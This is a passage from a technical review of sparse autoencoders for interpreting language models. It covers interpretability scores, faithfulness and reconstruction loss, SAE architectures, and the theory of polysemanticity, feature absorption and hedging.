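A good label would be more useful if it predicted what happens when researchers change the feature. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They calculated each SAE's autointerp score and then steered the model with 100 of that SAE's features. A language model rated the resulting text on whether it contained the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

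The SAEs' rankings by autointerp score and by steering performance had a Kendall correlation of 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means that the SAE with the better autointerp score also steered better in about 65% of all possible pairs, where chance would give 50%. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, with an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of 520 and above, it was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero.

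Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next token. Steering improved considerably, but the improvement had no clear correlation with the autointerp score (−0.069). They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. The result doesn't quite support that, because they correlated the score with each SAE's percentage improvement, not with how well it steered after the selection. An SAE that steered well from the start had less room to improve. They also compared average scores for whole SAEs, so the results don't show whether the best-labelled features within an SAE are the best to steer with.

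Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied discovery scores, which rank individual features by how closely their activity is associated with a behaviour. Like autointerp scores, discovery scores rely on when a feature is active, so they have a similar weakness. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

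Guo and colleagues tried to predict, across four models, whether ablating a feature would make the right answer more or less likely. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activation, were right in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear fit between the feature's activity and the output. The linear fit scored low partly because it used only the last token. It predicted no effect for features that were active only earlier in the text, and Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong.

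They also prove that activity data cannot, in general, show whether a unit affects the output. Suppose two numbers in a network are always equal on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first is perfectly correlated with the output, but changing it has no effect.

### Features that do not recur

If SAE features are the network's own parts, different SAEs trained on the same network should learn the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. They matched features between SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both methods gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

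For one design on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the proportion of shared features rose from only 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. Reconstruction was close to that of the full SAE much earlier, and the autointerp score did not improve steadily with more data. In another design, one matched pair of features was labelled "words related to medical topics" in the smaller run and mathematical expressions, code and lists in the larger one.

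These SAEs were trained on different amounts of data, so the low figures partly reflect incomplete training. But Chanin cites earlier work in which only about 30% of features recurred when researchers trained the same SAE on the same data from different random starting points. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study that may explain this. It found that the unstable features carry little information and lie in groups of directions that recur as a whole. Two SAEs might then describe the same part of activation space using different axes, and both sets of labels could be accurate without showing that the network itself uses those axes.

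### The case for the scores

An autointerp score is supposed to measure how well a label predicts a feature's activity, and it can do that in an untrained network too. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network performs a simple computation, preserving the structure of its input, and that the SAE may give a faithful interpretation of that computation. Even in an untrained network, a feature labelled "the word 'river'" may really respond to that word. On this view, researchers were wrong to treat the score as evidence that the network had learned or used the feature.

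The scores still carry some information. Heap and colleagues' control scored close to chance, and the smallest Pythia models showed a gap between trained and random weights, as did the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. According to Karvonen and colleagues, earlier work found that language models' judgements correlate with people's. In Wang and colleagues' study, the link with steering was strongest at an L0 of about 50, within the range researchers normally use. Guo and colleagues still recommend discovery scores for finding candidate features, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

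### When the trade-off belongs to the score

An insensitive describability score can hide a real trade-off. Suppose a new training method produces units that are much easier to describe but reconstruct the activations less well. If the old and new units both score about 0.9, the method will seem to have reduced faithfulness without making the units easier to describe. A method that improved reconstruction by making the units harder to describe would seem to have no drawback.

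The score can also create the appearance of a trade-off. Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often helps interpretability, while a higher L0 improves reconstruction. Part of this pattern could come from the test, because features are active more often at a high L0. If a feature is active in 30% of random passages, a judge that always answers "no" gets 7 out of 14 right instead of 10. An equally uninformative label would therefore score lower at a high L0, even if the feature was no harder to describe. A perfect label would score 100% at either L0, so this affects only imperfect labels.

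Ghosh and colleagues produced another apparent trade-off by changing only the training data. When they trained on activations chosen to be as different from each other as possible, rather than chosen at random, the autointerp score was higher in 79% of comparisons but reconstruction was generally worse. The selected activations were also unusually large. We can't tell from the score alone whether the features were easier to describe or had more distinctive strong examples, which make up much of the active part of the test.

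Korznikov and colleagues suggest running their frozen SAEs alongside any new design. Running them at every sparsity level would help here, because if the score also rose in the frozen SAEs, the rise would need an explanation other than better-learned features. Labels would also need testing on both weak and strong activations, since the "rivers" label scores 95% or 40% depending on which activations are tested.

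## How much behaviour is lost when features replace activations

Researchers measure the behavioural cost of a dictionary by running the model on the SAE's reconstructions instead of its own activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with nine open models. They trained each SAE on a middle layer, with an L0 of 64 and four times as many features as the activation has dimensions. Five of the models gave these results:

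| Model | Variance in the largest direction | FVE | FVE without that direction | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 71.6% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% | 0.080 |

Across all nine SAEs, the extra loss ranged from 0.08 to 0.24 nats per token, which raises perplexity by 8% to 27%. These SAEs were small and trained on only 5 million tokens, so better ones would probably add less loss. But each figure is for a single layer, and an explanation that used features at several layers could add more.

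The ordinary FVE predicted the extra loss poorly. Gemma-2-9B had the lowest FVE of the nine models but also the smallest extra loss, while Qwen-2.5-7B had a nearly perfect FVE and a larger extra loss.

### One direction that dominates the average

In many language models, a few entries of the activation are enormous on a small number of tokens, often including the first. Early MLPs write these values, and later attention heads attend heavily to the tokens that have them. In GPT-2, only 1.4% of tokens have such large activations, but these are so large that a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance.

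An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, so nearly all its error lies elsewhere. Delisle and Tan call the remaining variance "content". If $w$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance, then

$$1 - \text{FVE} \approx (1 - w)(1 - \text{FVE}_{\text{content}})$$

For GPT-2, the SAE leaves 14.06% of the content unexplained, but content is only 3.15% of the variance. The unexplained content is therefore 0.44% of the total variance, which gives an FVE of 99.6%. This is close to the made-up example with variances of 99 and 1, but it happens in real models.

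A large error in the content would not matter if it had no effect on the later layers. To test whether it does, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back, unchanged, to the reconstruction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the content FVE rose from 67% to 78% and the extra loss fell by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. The ordinary FVE barely reflected this improvement, rising from 99.96% to 99.98%. In the other models, the extra loss fell by only 1% to 11%.

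The same change sometimes made features easier to describe. For the 100 most important features in Pythia-1.4B, the score for predicting activity from labels rose from 0.55 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. When the labelling model and the judge swapped roles, it rose from 0.67 to 0.74. Scores fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, so the improvement isn't general. But in some models the original SAE was worse on both counts, so there was no trade-off.

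Not all published FVE figures have this problem. In the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, the unexplained share was only 2–5% higher for the content than overall. In Qwen Scope, it was typically about 99 times as high until Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of activations that were unusually large.

### L0, dictionary size and layer

Raising L0 reduces the error but gives a person more features to read for each token. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained share of the content was 18.3% at an L0 of 32, 14.9% at 64 and 11.3% at 128. Doubling the dictionary from 3,072 to 6,144 features helped less, reducing the unexplained share from 14.9% to 13.1% with L0 fixed at 64.

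The effect on behaviour also depends on where researchers put the SAE. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of every layer in two Qwen3 models. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, reconstructions of the residual stream and MLP outputs did little damage in the first two layers, much more in the third to fifth, and gradually less after that. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model mixes features more strongly in those early layers, but they did not test this.

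Replacing attention outputs degraded the model's predictions more than replacing the residual stream, even though the residual stream carries the output of all earlier layers. FVE did not predict this. In the 4-billion-parameter model, FVE was high for attention outputs and notably lower for MLP outputs in the middle layers, yet the MLP reconstructions preserved the model's predictions better.

In the smaller model, raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed FVE but generally improved predictions. Someone using only FVE to choose L0 would have concluded that the extra features were not worth having.

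### The GPT-4 estimate

The best-known estimate of lost behaviour is from 2024, when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations five-sixths of the way through the network with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE. The resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Yet the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss on the usual scale, where 0% is the result of setting the activations to zero.

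A hypothetical example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose that zeroing the layer raises the loss by 10 nats. An SAE that recovers 98.2% of this still leaves the loss 0.18 nats above the original model's. If training with ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.18 nats, the model with the SAE does only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

Researchers have since changed how they train and check SAEs, so the 10% figure does not measure current methods. It also cannot be compared directly with Delisle and Tan's 0.08 to 0.24 nats, because converting those losses into compute requires knowing how each model's loss falls as its training compute grows.

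Larger dictionaries should reduce the loss of behaviour, but Gao and colleagues found signs of a limit. Their formula for reconstruction error in GPT-4 includes a term that depends on L0 but not on dictionary size. This term is about 20% of the variance at an L0 of 32 and 18% at 128. The formula fitted the dictionary sizes they tried, but the limit can't be strict, since an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything. They suspected that activations contain noise or other structure that sparse features capture badly.

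The GPT-4 test also gave the later layers the exact strength of every feature, which a person reading labels wouldn't have. Gao and colleagues tried a stricter test on GPT-2 small. They described each feature with short token patterns, predicted its strength from those patterns, and fed the model a reconstruction made from the predictions. The reconstruction preserved more of the model's performance than pairs of adjacent tokens could explain.

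Sparser dictionaries did better on this test, although they do worse when the model gets the exact feature strengths. Lowering L0 makes a feature's activity easier to predict from a description, and here that outweighed the extra reconstruction error. Whether sparsity reduces faithfulness therefore depends on whether the explanation consists of the features themselves or of people's descriptions of them. The descriptions in this test were very simple, so richer ones might change the result.

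### Errors that do more damage than random ones

Also in 2024, the researcher Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors were unusually harmful for their size. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small's residual stream with SAE reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the original. On 2 million tokens, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. The ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7 for SAEs on the attention heads' outputs.

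Gurnee found that shrunken feature strengths did not account for the gap. Errors that build up over a passage did not explain it either, because the gap remained when he replaced the activation of a single token. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as random errors, but others were far worse, so an average would understate how much harm a reconstruction can do at a particular token.

A plausible reason is that most of a random error lies in dimensions the model doesn't use. Suppose the later layers depend on 50 of the 768 dimensions. On average, only 6.5% of a random error's squared length would lie in those 50. If an SAE drops a weak feature that the model uses, all of the resulting error may lie there.

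Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), who discuss Gurnee's result in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found further evidence that SAE errors are systematic. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length, which would be impossible if the errors were random. They also found that larger SAEs had high error in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. They suggest that the error comes partly from the SAE itself, and not only from features it has yet to learn. If so, enlarging the dictionary would not remove all of it.

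### Equal errors that preserve different information

Two reconstructions can preserve different information even if their errors are the same size and their codes are equally sparse. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proves this for linear readouts, which use a weighted sum of an activation's entries to predict a property of the text, such as whether it is in French.

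Deshpande's proof needs only two tokens, with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One dictionary reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one feature per token.

Suppose we fit a readout that should give 1 for the first token and 0 for the second, with a penalty on large weights. Fitted to the original activations, the readout gives only 0.5 for the first token because of the penalty. Fitted to the first dictionary's reconstructions, it gives 0.69, while with the second dictionary's it still gives 0.5. If the readout should pick out the second token instead, only the first dictionary leaves the output unchanged. The two dictionaries have the same squared error and L0, but someone who cares about a particular property of the text would prefer one of them.

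A decoder-preserving SAE has an extra loss term that compares readouts fitted to the original activations with readouts fitted to the reconstructions. The term penalises differences between their predictions for many random targets. ("Decoder" here means the readout, not the part of the SAE that rebuilds the activation.) In three pairs of training runs on GPT-2 small, the term reduced the disagreement on new text by about 11%, with almost no change in squared error or L0.

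The new SAEs also preserved the model's predictions on ordinary text slightly better, with a KL divergence 1–3% lower. But they did worse on a task where the model had to choose between two names. The original model was right 99.7% of the time. With the new SAEs, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary SAEs, a difference that an average over ordinary text would not have shown.

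The features did not become easier to read either. Deshpande compared one pair of SAEs for a small Pythia model by trying to recognise labelled concepts from only five features at a time, and the new SAE did very slightly worse. These experiments cover small models, and they fit a new readout to each reconstruction, whereas the model's own later layers are fixed. They are better evidence that squared error leaves something out than that this particular term should replace it.

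### TopK, Gated and JumpReLU

Most attempts to improve faithfulness at a given L0 change how the SAE selects its active features. The three best-known designs all avoid the shrinkage caused by the original penalty on feature strengths.

TopK drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of features. Gao and colleagues found that it reconstructed activations better than the original ReLU design at the same L0, and that the model's predictions improved even more than the squared error did. The features also remained describable. Simple token patterns covered more than 1.5 times as much of the activity of TopK features as of ReLU features, with only slightly more false alarms.

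But the original penalty produced the same important features more consistently across training runs than TopK does. Delisle and Tan compared SAEs trained from different random starting points, looking at the 50 features whose removal did the most damage. In GPT-2, only 5.5% of these features recurred with TopK, compared with 100% under the original penalty. TopK can rebuild the dominant direction from many features that point only partly along it, because their unwanted components cancel. Many combinations of features work equally well, so different training runs find different ones.

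A penalty on strengths discourages such a combination, because it needs larger strengths than a single well-aligned feature. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty to TopK in GPT-2, the share of important features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 and the content error changed by less than 1%, so in this case at least, the features became more consistent with almost no loss of faithfulness.

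A Gated SAE calculates separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first calculation, so it doesn't shrink the strengths, and an extra reconstruction term helps train that first calculation. Gao and colleagues found that Gated SAEs reconstructed GPT-2 activations about as well as TopK SAEs. The consistency of the Gated SAEs' important features varied by model, with 99% recurring in Llama-3.1-8B and 11% in GPT-2.

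JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold $\theta$. A strength above the threshold stays as it is, and anything below becomes zero. The loss penalises the number of active features directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

Training a JumpReLU SAE requires an approximate gradient for the thresholds, but the SAE can use many features on a complicated token and few on a simple one, which ordinary TopK can't do. JumpReLU can be difficult to train. When Deshpande tried it on GPT-2 at four settings, L0 missed its target every time, and around half of the features were inactive in the worst cases. But those runs were short, and He and colleagues trained their whole collection with JumpReLU.

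### Training on the model's outputs

Braun and colleagues trained end-to-end SAEs to minimize the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the SAE in place. This divergence penalizes an error only as much as the error changes the output. One version uses only the divergence, and another adds a reconstruction term. They reported that these SAEs preserved more of the model's performance with fewer active features and were no less interpretable.

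The finding that describability doesn't drop is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the usual describability scores barely differ between SAEs. Training an SAE only to minimise the divergence also puts mechanistic faithfulness at risk, because the SAE isn't trained to reproduce the original activation. It can drop whatever the later layers don't use, which may be desirable, but it can also produce an unusual activation that leads to the same output. The features would then describe a computation that the model doesn't normally perform. Adding a reconstruction term to the loss makes this less likely.

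End-to-end training also takes a lot of compute, since every step runs the rest of the language model. Deshpande cites a 2025 paper by Adam Karvonen in which a short final round of training on both squared error and KL divergence recovered much of the benefit with less compute.

### Reconstruction and concepts in SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether better reconstruction at a given L0 means better features, which would let researchers choose among these designs by reconstruction alone. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. In Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 below 100, the model's loss was best preserved by BatchTopK, which works like TopK but shares its budget of active features across a batch of tokens. TopK came next, followed by JumpReLU, Gated and Matryoshka SAEs, with the original ReLU design last. At an L0 between 100 and 500, most of the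 differences became small.

The designs ranked differently on other tasks. Above an L0 of 200, the ReLU design was the best at recognising a labelled concept from a single feature, although it was the worst at preserving the loss. Karvonen and colleagues consider good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient. A study by Heap and colleagues illustrates why it is not sufficient, since SAEs often reconstructed the activations of untrained networks about as well as those of trained ones.

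The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, differed most from the rest. Its features come in a fixed order, and training requires the first group to reconstruct the activation without help from the others, then the first two groups together, and so on. If $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, the loss adds up the errors for several values of $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

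This discourages feature absorption, such as a "mammal" feature that stays inactive on pigs. If "mammal" is in the first group and "pig" is in a later one, the first group has to represent pigs without the "pig" feature, so "mammal" must be active. The early features can't specialise as freely, which may be why the full dictionary reconstructs slightly less well.

At an L0 of 40 to 200, the Matryoshka SAE was the best design on five of the eight measures, although it preserved the loss less well than TopK and BatchTopK. Two of those five results are now weak evidence, because they came from tests that remove a concept by ablating a few features, and Chanin later recommended against using either test. On synthetic data, a dictionary of the true features scored lower on one of them than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Scores on the standard version of the other had almost no correlation with how well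 an SAE had recovered the true features. Both scores could fall as an SAE trained for longer.

The remaining wins were for less absorption, better recognition of concepts from single features, and cleaner editing of facts. Chanin found that the fact-editing test and an improved version of the recognition test could detect small but real differences between similar SAEs. He did not audit the absorption measure. The patterns also differed substantially in the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because it represents the tested concepts less well.

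The Matryoshka SAE still provides some evidence of a trade-off, since it reconstructs activations a little less accurately but its features match concepts more reliably. When Karvonen and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries, reconstruction generally improved along with the labels, but absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE, so more features had arbitrary exceptions that a short label would leave out.

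## Whether the trade-off is mathematically unavoidable

Experiments on trained dictionaries can't show that the trade-off is unavoidable, because a better training method might remove it. In May 2026, Mencattini and colleagues tried to prove that an SAE whose features each stand for one concept has to be less accurate or less sparse than one whose features may mix concepts. The proof is sound but establishes less than that, because whether any accuracy or sparsity is lost, and how much, depends on how many features the dictionary has and how many can be active at once.

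### Rate, distortion and polysemanticity

The theory starts with a simple model of activations. There are $n$ concepts, each with its own direction $v_\ell$, and each concept is either present ($c_\ell = 1$) or absent ($c_\ell = 0$). The activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts that are present:

$$x = \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} c_\ell v_\ell$$

Mencattini and colleagues compare an SAE to a way of sending messages. The sender transmits the sparse code, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activation. Information theorists call the size of the message its rate and the error in the rebuilt signal its distortion. Here the rate $R$ is the average number of active features (L0), and the distortion $D$ is the average squared error.

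They add a third quantity, polysemanticity, which compares each of the dictionary's $m$ feature directions $d_i$ with the closest true concept:

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)\right)$$

A feature that points exactly along one concept contributes 0 to the average. A feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it contributes 0.5. $P$ does not penalise duplicates, so a dictionary whose features all point along the same concept would get a perfect 0. Researchers can calculate $P$ only when they know the true concepts, which in practice limits it to synthetic data.

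The central object of the theory is the lowest rate that any dictionary can achieve within a limit $D_0$ on distortion and a limit $P_0$ on polysemanticity:

$$R^*(D_0, P_0) = \inf\{R : D \le D_0,\ P \le P_0\}$$

### Three concepts and two features

Suppose there are three concepts but the dictionary has only two features, which may both be active at once. Concepts i and j often occur together, as "doctor" and "hospital" might, while k usually occurs alone. The concepts' directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so the squared error is the number of concepts the reconstruction misses plus the number it wrongly adds.

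The best monosemantic dictionary has features for i and j, which are present 37% and 33% of the time, and leaves out k, which is present 30% of the time. The alternative has a feature for k and a merged feature, "i+j", which is active only when i and j are both present and adds both directions to the reconstruction.

| Concepts present | Probability | Error with i and j | Error with i+j and k |
|---|---|---|---|
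| None | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| i | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| j | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| k | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| i and j | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| i and k | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| j and k | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| i, j and k | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |

The monosemantic dictionary has an average error of 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.30. The merged dictionary has an average error of 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.20, so it reconstructs the activations better even though one of its features mixes two concepts. Its polysemanticity is 0.25, because the merged feature contributes 0.5 and the feature for k contributes 0.

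The merged dictionary is also sparser, with 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55 active features on average, compared with 0.37 + 0.33 = 0.70 for the monosemantic one. Merging works well here because i and j rarely occur without each other. When only one of them occurs, the merged dictionary misses it.

Mencattini and colleagues prove a simple law for monosemantic dictionaries in this model, provided that each feature has its own concept and is active only when that concept is present:

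$$D + R = \mathbb{E}\lVert c \rVert_0$$

The right-hand side is the expected number of concepts present. The law holds because each active feature adds 1 to the rate and removes 1 from the error. In the example, one concept is present on average, and the sum is 0.30 + 0.70 = 1.00. The law doesn't hold for the merged dictionary, where the sum is only 0.75, because a single active feature accounts for two concepts whenever i and j occur together, which happens 25% of the time.

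### What the monotonicity theorem proves

The general theorem makes no assumptions about the concepts. It shows that neither $R^*(D_0, P_0)$ nor the lowest distortion at a given rate can fall when the limit on polysemanticity becomes stricter. The proof is short. Every dictionary that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one, so tightening the limit can only remove candidates, and the best remaining candidate can't be better than the best in the original set.

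The same reasoning shows that the cheapest flat with a balcony never costs less than the cheapest flat. It doesn't depend on what polysemanticity means, so the theorem would still hold if $P$ counted the features whose labels began with a vowel.

The theorem also allows the penalty to be zero, because the best unconstrained solution may already meet the constraint. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can be zero for some data, although they also write that reducing polysemanticity is "never a free lunch". The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, which would require showing that the penalty is always greater than zero.

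A further theorem, on the "rate tax", shows that a monosemantic dictionary must exceed the rate budget to match the error of the best polysemantic one. This follows directly from the theorem's assumption that every monosemantic dictionary within the budget has a larger error. The theorem's contribution is a lower bound on the rate needed. According to the law, the rate must be at least the expected number of concepts present, minus the largest error that a monosemantic dictionary can have while still matching the polysemantic one.

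### How the assumptions affect the cost

These calculations assume that concepts are perpendicular, equally strong and either fully present or absent. They also assume that features write whole concepts and that the SAE has no biases, the constants that a real SAE adds in its encoder and decoder.

Changing one assumption can reverse the result. Suppose that k occurs alone only 5% of the time instead of 20%, and that no concept is present in the remaining 15%. The monosemantic dictionary's error falls to 0.15 while the merged one's stays at 0.20, so using describable units no longer reduces accuracy. But if the merged feature's strength can vary, as in a real SAE, it can respond to i alone by adding half of i and half of j. The squared error is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 instead of 1, and the merged dictionary's average error drops to 0.10, below the monosemantic dictionary's 0.15.

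This smaller error is a doubtful gain in faithfulness, because the reconstruction now contains some of j when j is absent. The monosemantic dictionary's reconstruction leaves out k but never includes a concept that is absent.

The trade-off doesn't seem to require perpendicular concepts. Mencattini and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic activations with 20 concepts in six dimensions, so the concepts' directions can't all be perpendicular. They added a penalty on polysemanticity and varied its size along with the number of active features. When they tightened the limit on any one of polysemanticity, rate, or distortion, the best achievable values of the other two got worse. However, these results come from trained SAEs, and the penalty may have made training harder. Some of the extra error could come from that difficulty rather than from the lack of a better dictionary.

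### A dictionary with enough features

The conflict between accuracy and monosemanticity in the example disappears if the dictionary has a third feature and all three can be active:

| Features | Error | Average number active |
|---|---|---|
| i, j | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| i+j, k | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| i, j, k | 0 | 1.00 |
| i, j, k, i+j | 0 | 0.75 |
| One for each combination | 0 | 0.65 |

With three monosemantic features, the reconstruction is perfect, but L0 is higher. So in this model, people can have both describable units and faithful reconstructions if they accept longer explanations.

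But extra features don't remove the incentive to merge. In the fourth dictionary, the "i+j" feature replaces the separate features for i and j whenever both concepts are present, which lowers the rate without adding any error. A training method that rewards sparsity would favor it over the monosemantic dictionary. The last dictionary is sparser still, but this approach soon becomes impractical because twenty concepts can occur in more than a million combinations.

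*Complete or Sparse* (2026) offers some theoretical support for the claim that separate concepts can be recovered when their directions overlap. In its idealised setting, sparse coding can recover concepts from polysemantic activations if few are present at once and no small group of concept directions is linearly dependent. Recovery generally fails when the network has too little capacity for its concepts. Even when recovery is possible in principle, SAE training may settle on a different dictionary.

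### Absorption

Many concepts in language imply a more general one. This leads to feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive in some cases that its label covers. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied the concepts "starts with S" and "short". An SAE can build the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature, so that it represents the word "short" with one active feature instead of two.

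They prove that this lowers the training loss even when the dictionary has a feature for every concept. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the general concept occurs without the specific one, $p_{12}$ the probability that both occur, and $\delta$ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, while the average sum of the features' strengths is

$$p_1 + p_{12}(2 - \delta)$$

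With $p_1 = 0.20$ and $p_{12} = 0.05$, full absorption lowers this sum from 0.30 to 0.25. If the directions must have length 1, as is usual, the merged feature needs a strength of 1.41 and the sum is 0.27, still below 0.30. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on data with these probabilities, and it learned the absorbed solution, but it recovered all the concepts correctly when they occurred independently.

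The same thing happens in language models. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a feature responded to most tokens that start with S but not to "short". A separate "short" feature pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active as the main feature normally was, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. That effect was no longer significant after the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction.

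Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their test probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature dominates.

In the proof, absorption trades describability for sparsity, so the SAE's labels become less accurate while its reconstruction can stay perfectly faithful.

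### Hedging

A dictionary with too few features has a different problem, which is that a single feature can mix concepts that occur together. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with only one feature on activations containing two concepts. The second concept occurred in 20% of the cases where the first did, and never without it. Ideally, the feature would represent only the first concept, but its direction also included some of the second. Its similarity to the second concept was about a quarter of its similarity to the first.

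Squared error encourages this because the fixed reconstruction with the lowest expected error is an average. If the first concept $f_1$ is present and the SAE cannot detect whether the second concept $f_2$ is too, that average is $f_1 + 0.2f_2$. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, since the mixed feature is active no more often than a pure one would be.

The SAE's bias also matters. It can supply the average amount of $f_2$ that occurs without $f_1$, so the feature only has to supply the difference. If the feature always has the same strength, the amount of $f_2$ mixed into it is

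$$P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)$$

When the concepts are independent, this difference is zero. In that experiment, the feature learned only $f_1$ and the bias learned the average amount of $f_2$. When $f_2$ occurred less often with $f_1$ than without it, the feature learned a negative amount of $f_2$, as the formula predicts.

The bias may explain a disagreement about why concepts merge. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts merge because they often occur together, whether or not they are correlated. Their model has no biases, so the features have to supply all of $f_2$'s average, even when the concepts are independent. Real SAEs do have biases, so correlation may predict merging better in them.

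Absorption and hedging can look alike to someone reading a label, but they have different causes and respond differently to the size of the dictionary:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Rewarding sparsity | Rewarding reconstruction |
| Relation between concepts | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Features available | One for each concept | Too few |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Usually worse | Usually better |

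To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained SAEs and continued training. The old features lost some of the directions that the new ones took over, as expected if they had been hedging. The effect shrank substantially as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 features, but it never reached zero. In a small synthetic test, an SAE with a feature for each of two correlated concepts learned both correctly.

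Enlarging a real dictionary reduces hedging but tends to worsen absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which require small groups of features to reconstruct activations on their own, reduce absorption but increase hedging because those groups are narrow. The two errors push features in opposite directions. In a toy model with one general concept and three specific ones, giving the small group's loss a weight of 0.25 made the errors nearly cancel. In other cases, no single weight could cancel all the errors.

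### When too few features are active

Hedging also occurs when a dictionary has the right number of features but too few of them can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made synthetic activations from 50 perpendicular concepts, with an average of 11 present at a time. They call this average the true L0. They then trained SAEs with 50 features at different values of L0.

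The SAE recovered every concept at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every feature mixed several concepts, yet the squared error was only 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a correct dictionary limited to the same L0. The correct dictionary had to leave out the concepts that didn't fit, while mixed features can use correlations between concepts to recover part of what is missing.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that training moves away from the correct dictionary in this situation, even if it starts there. Suppose feature $i$ is active and concept $j$ is present, but $j$'s own feature is not among those allowed to be active. Call this event $A$, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two concepts. If the direction of feature $i$ tilts towards $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the expected squared error changes by approximately

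$$-2\varepsilon \, P(A) \, \mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

The tilt also does harm when $j$ is absent or already has an active feature, but this harm is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so the benefit outweighs it when the tilt is small enough. The proof assumes an SAE without biases, but the experiments were not restricted to this case.

An L0 that is too high also causes errors. At an L0 of 18, many features were still correct, but some were mixtures. The correct dictionary remained available, but training did not find it. Starting with a high L0 and lowering it to 11 during training led to the correct features. Starting too low and raising it left many features wrong.

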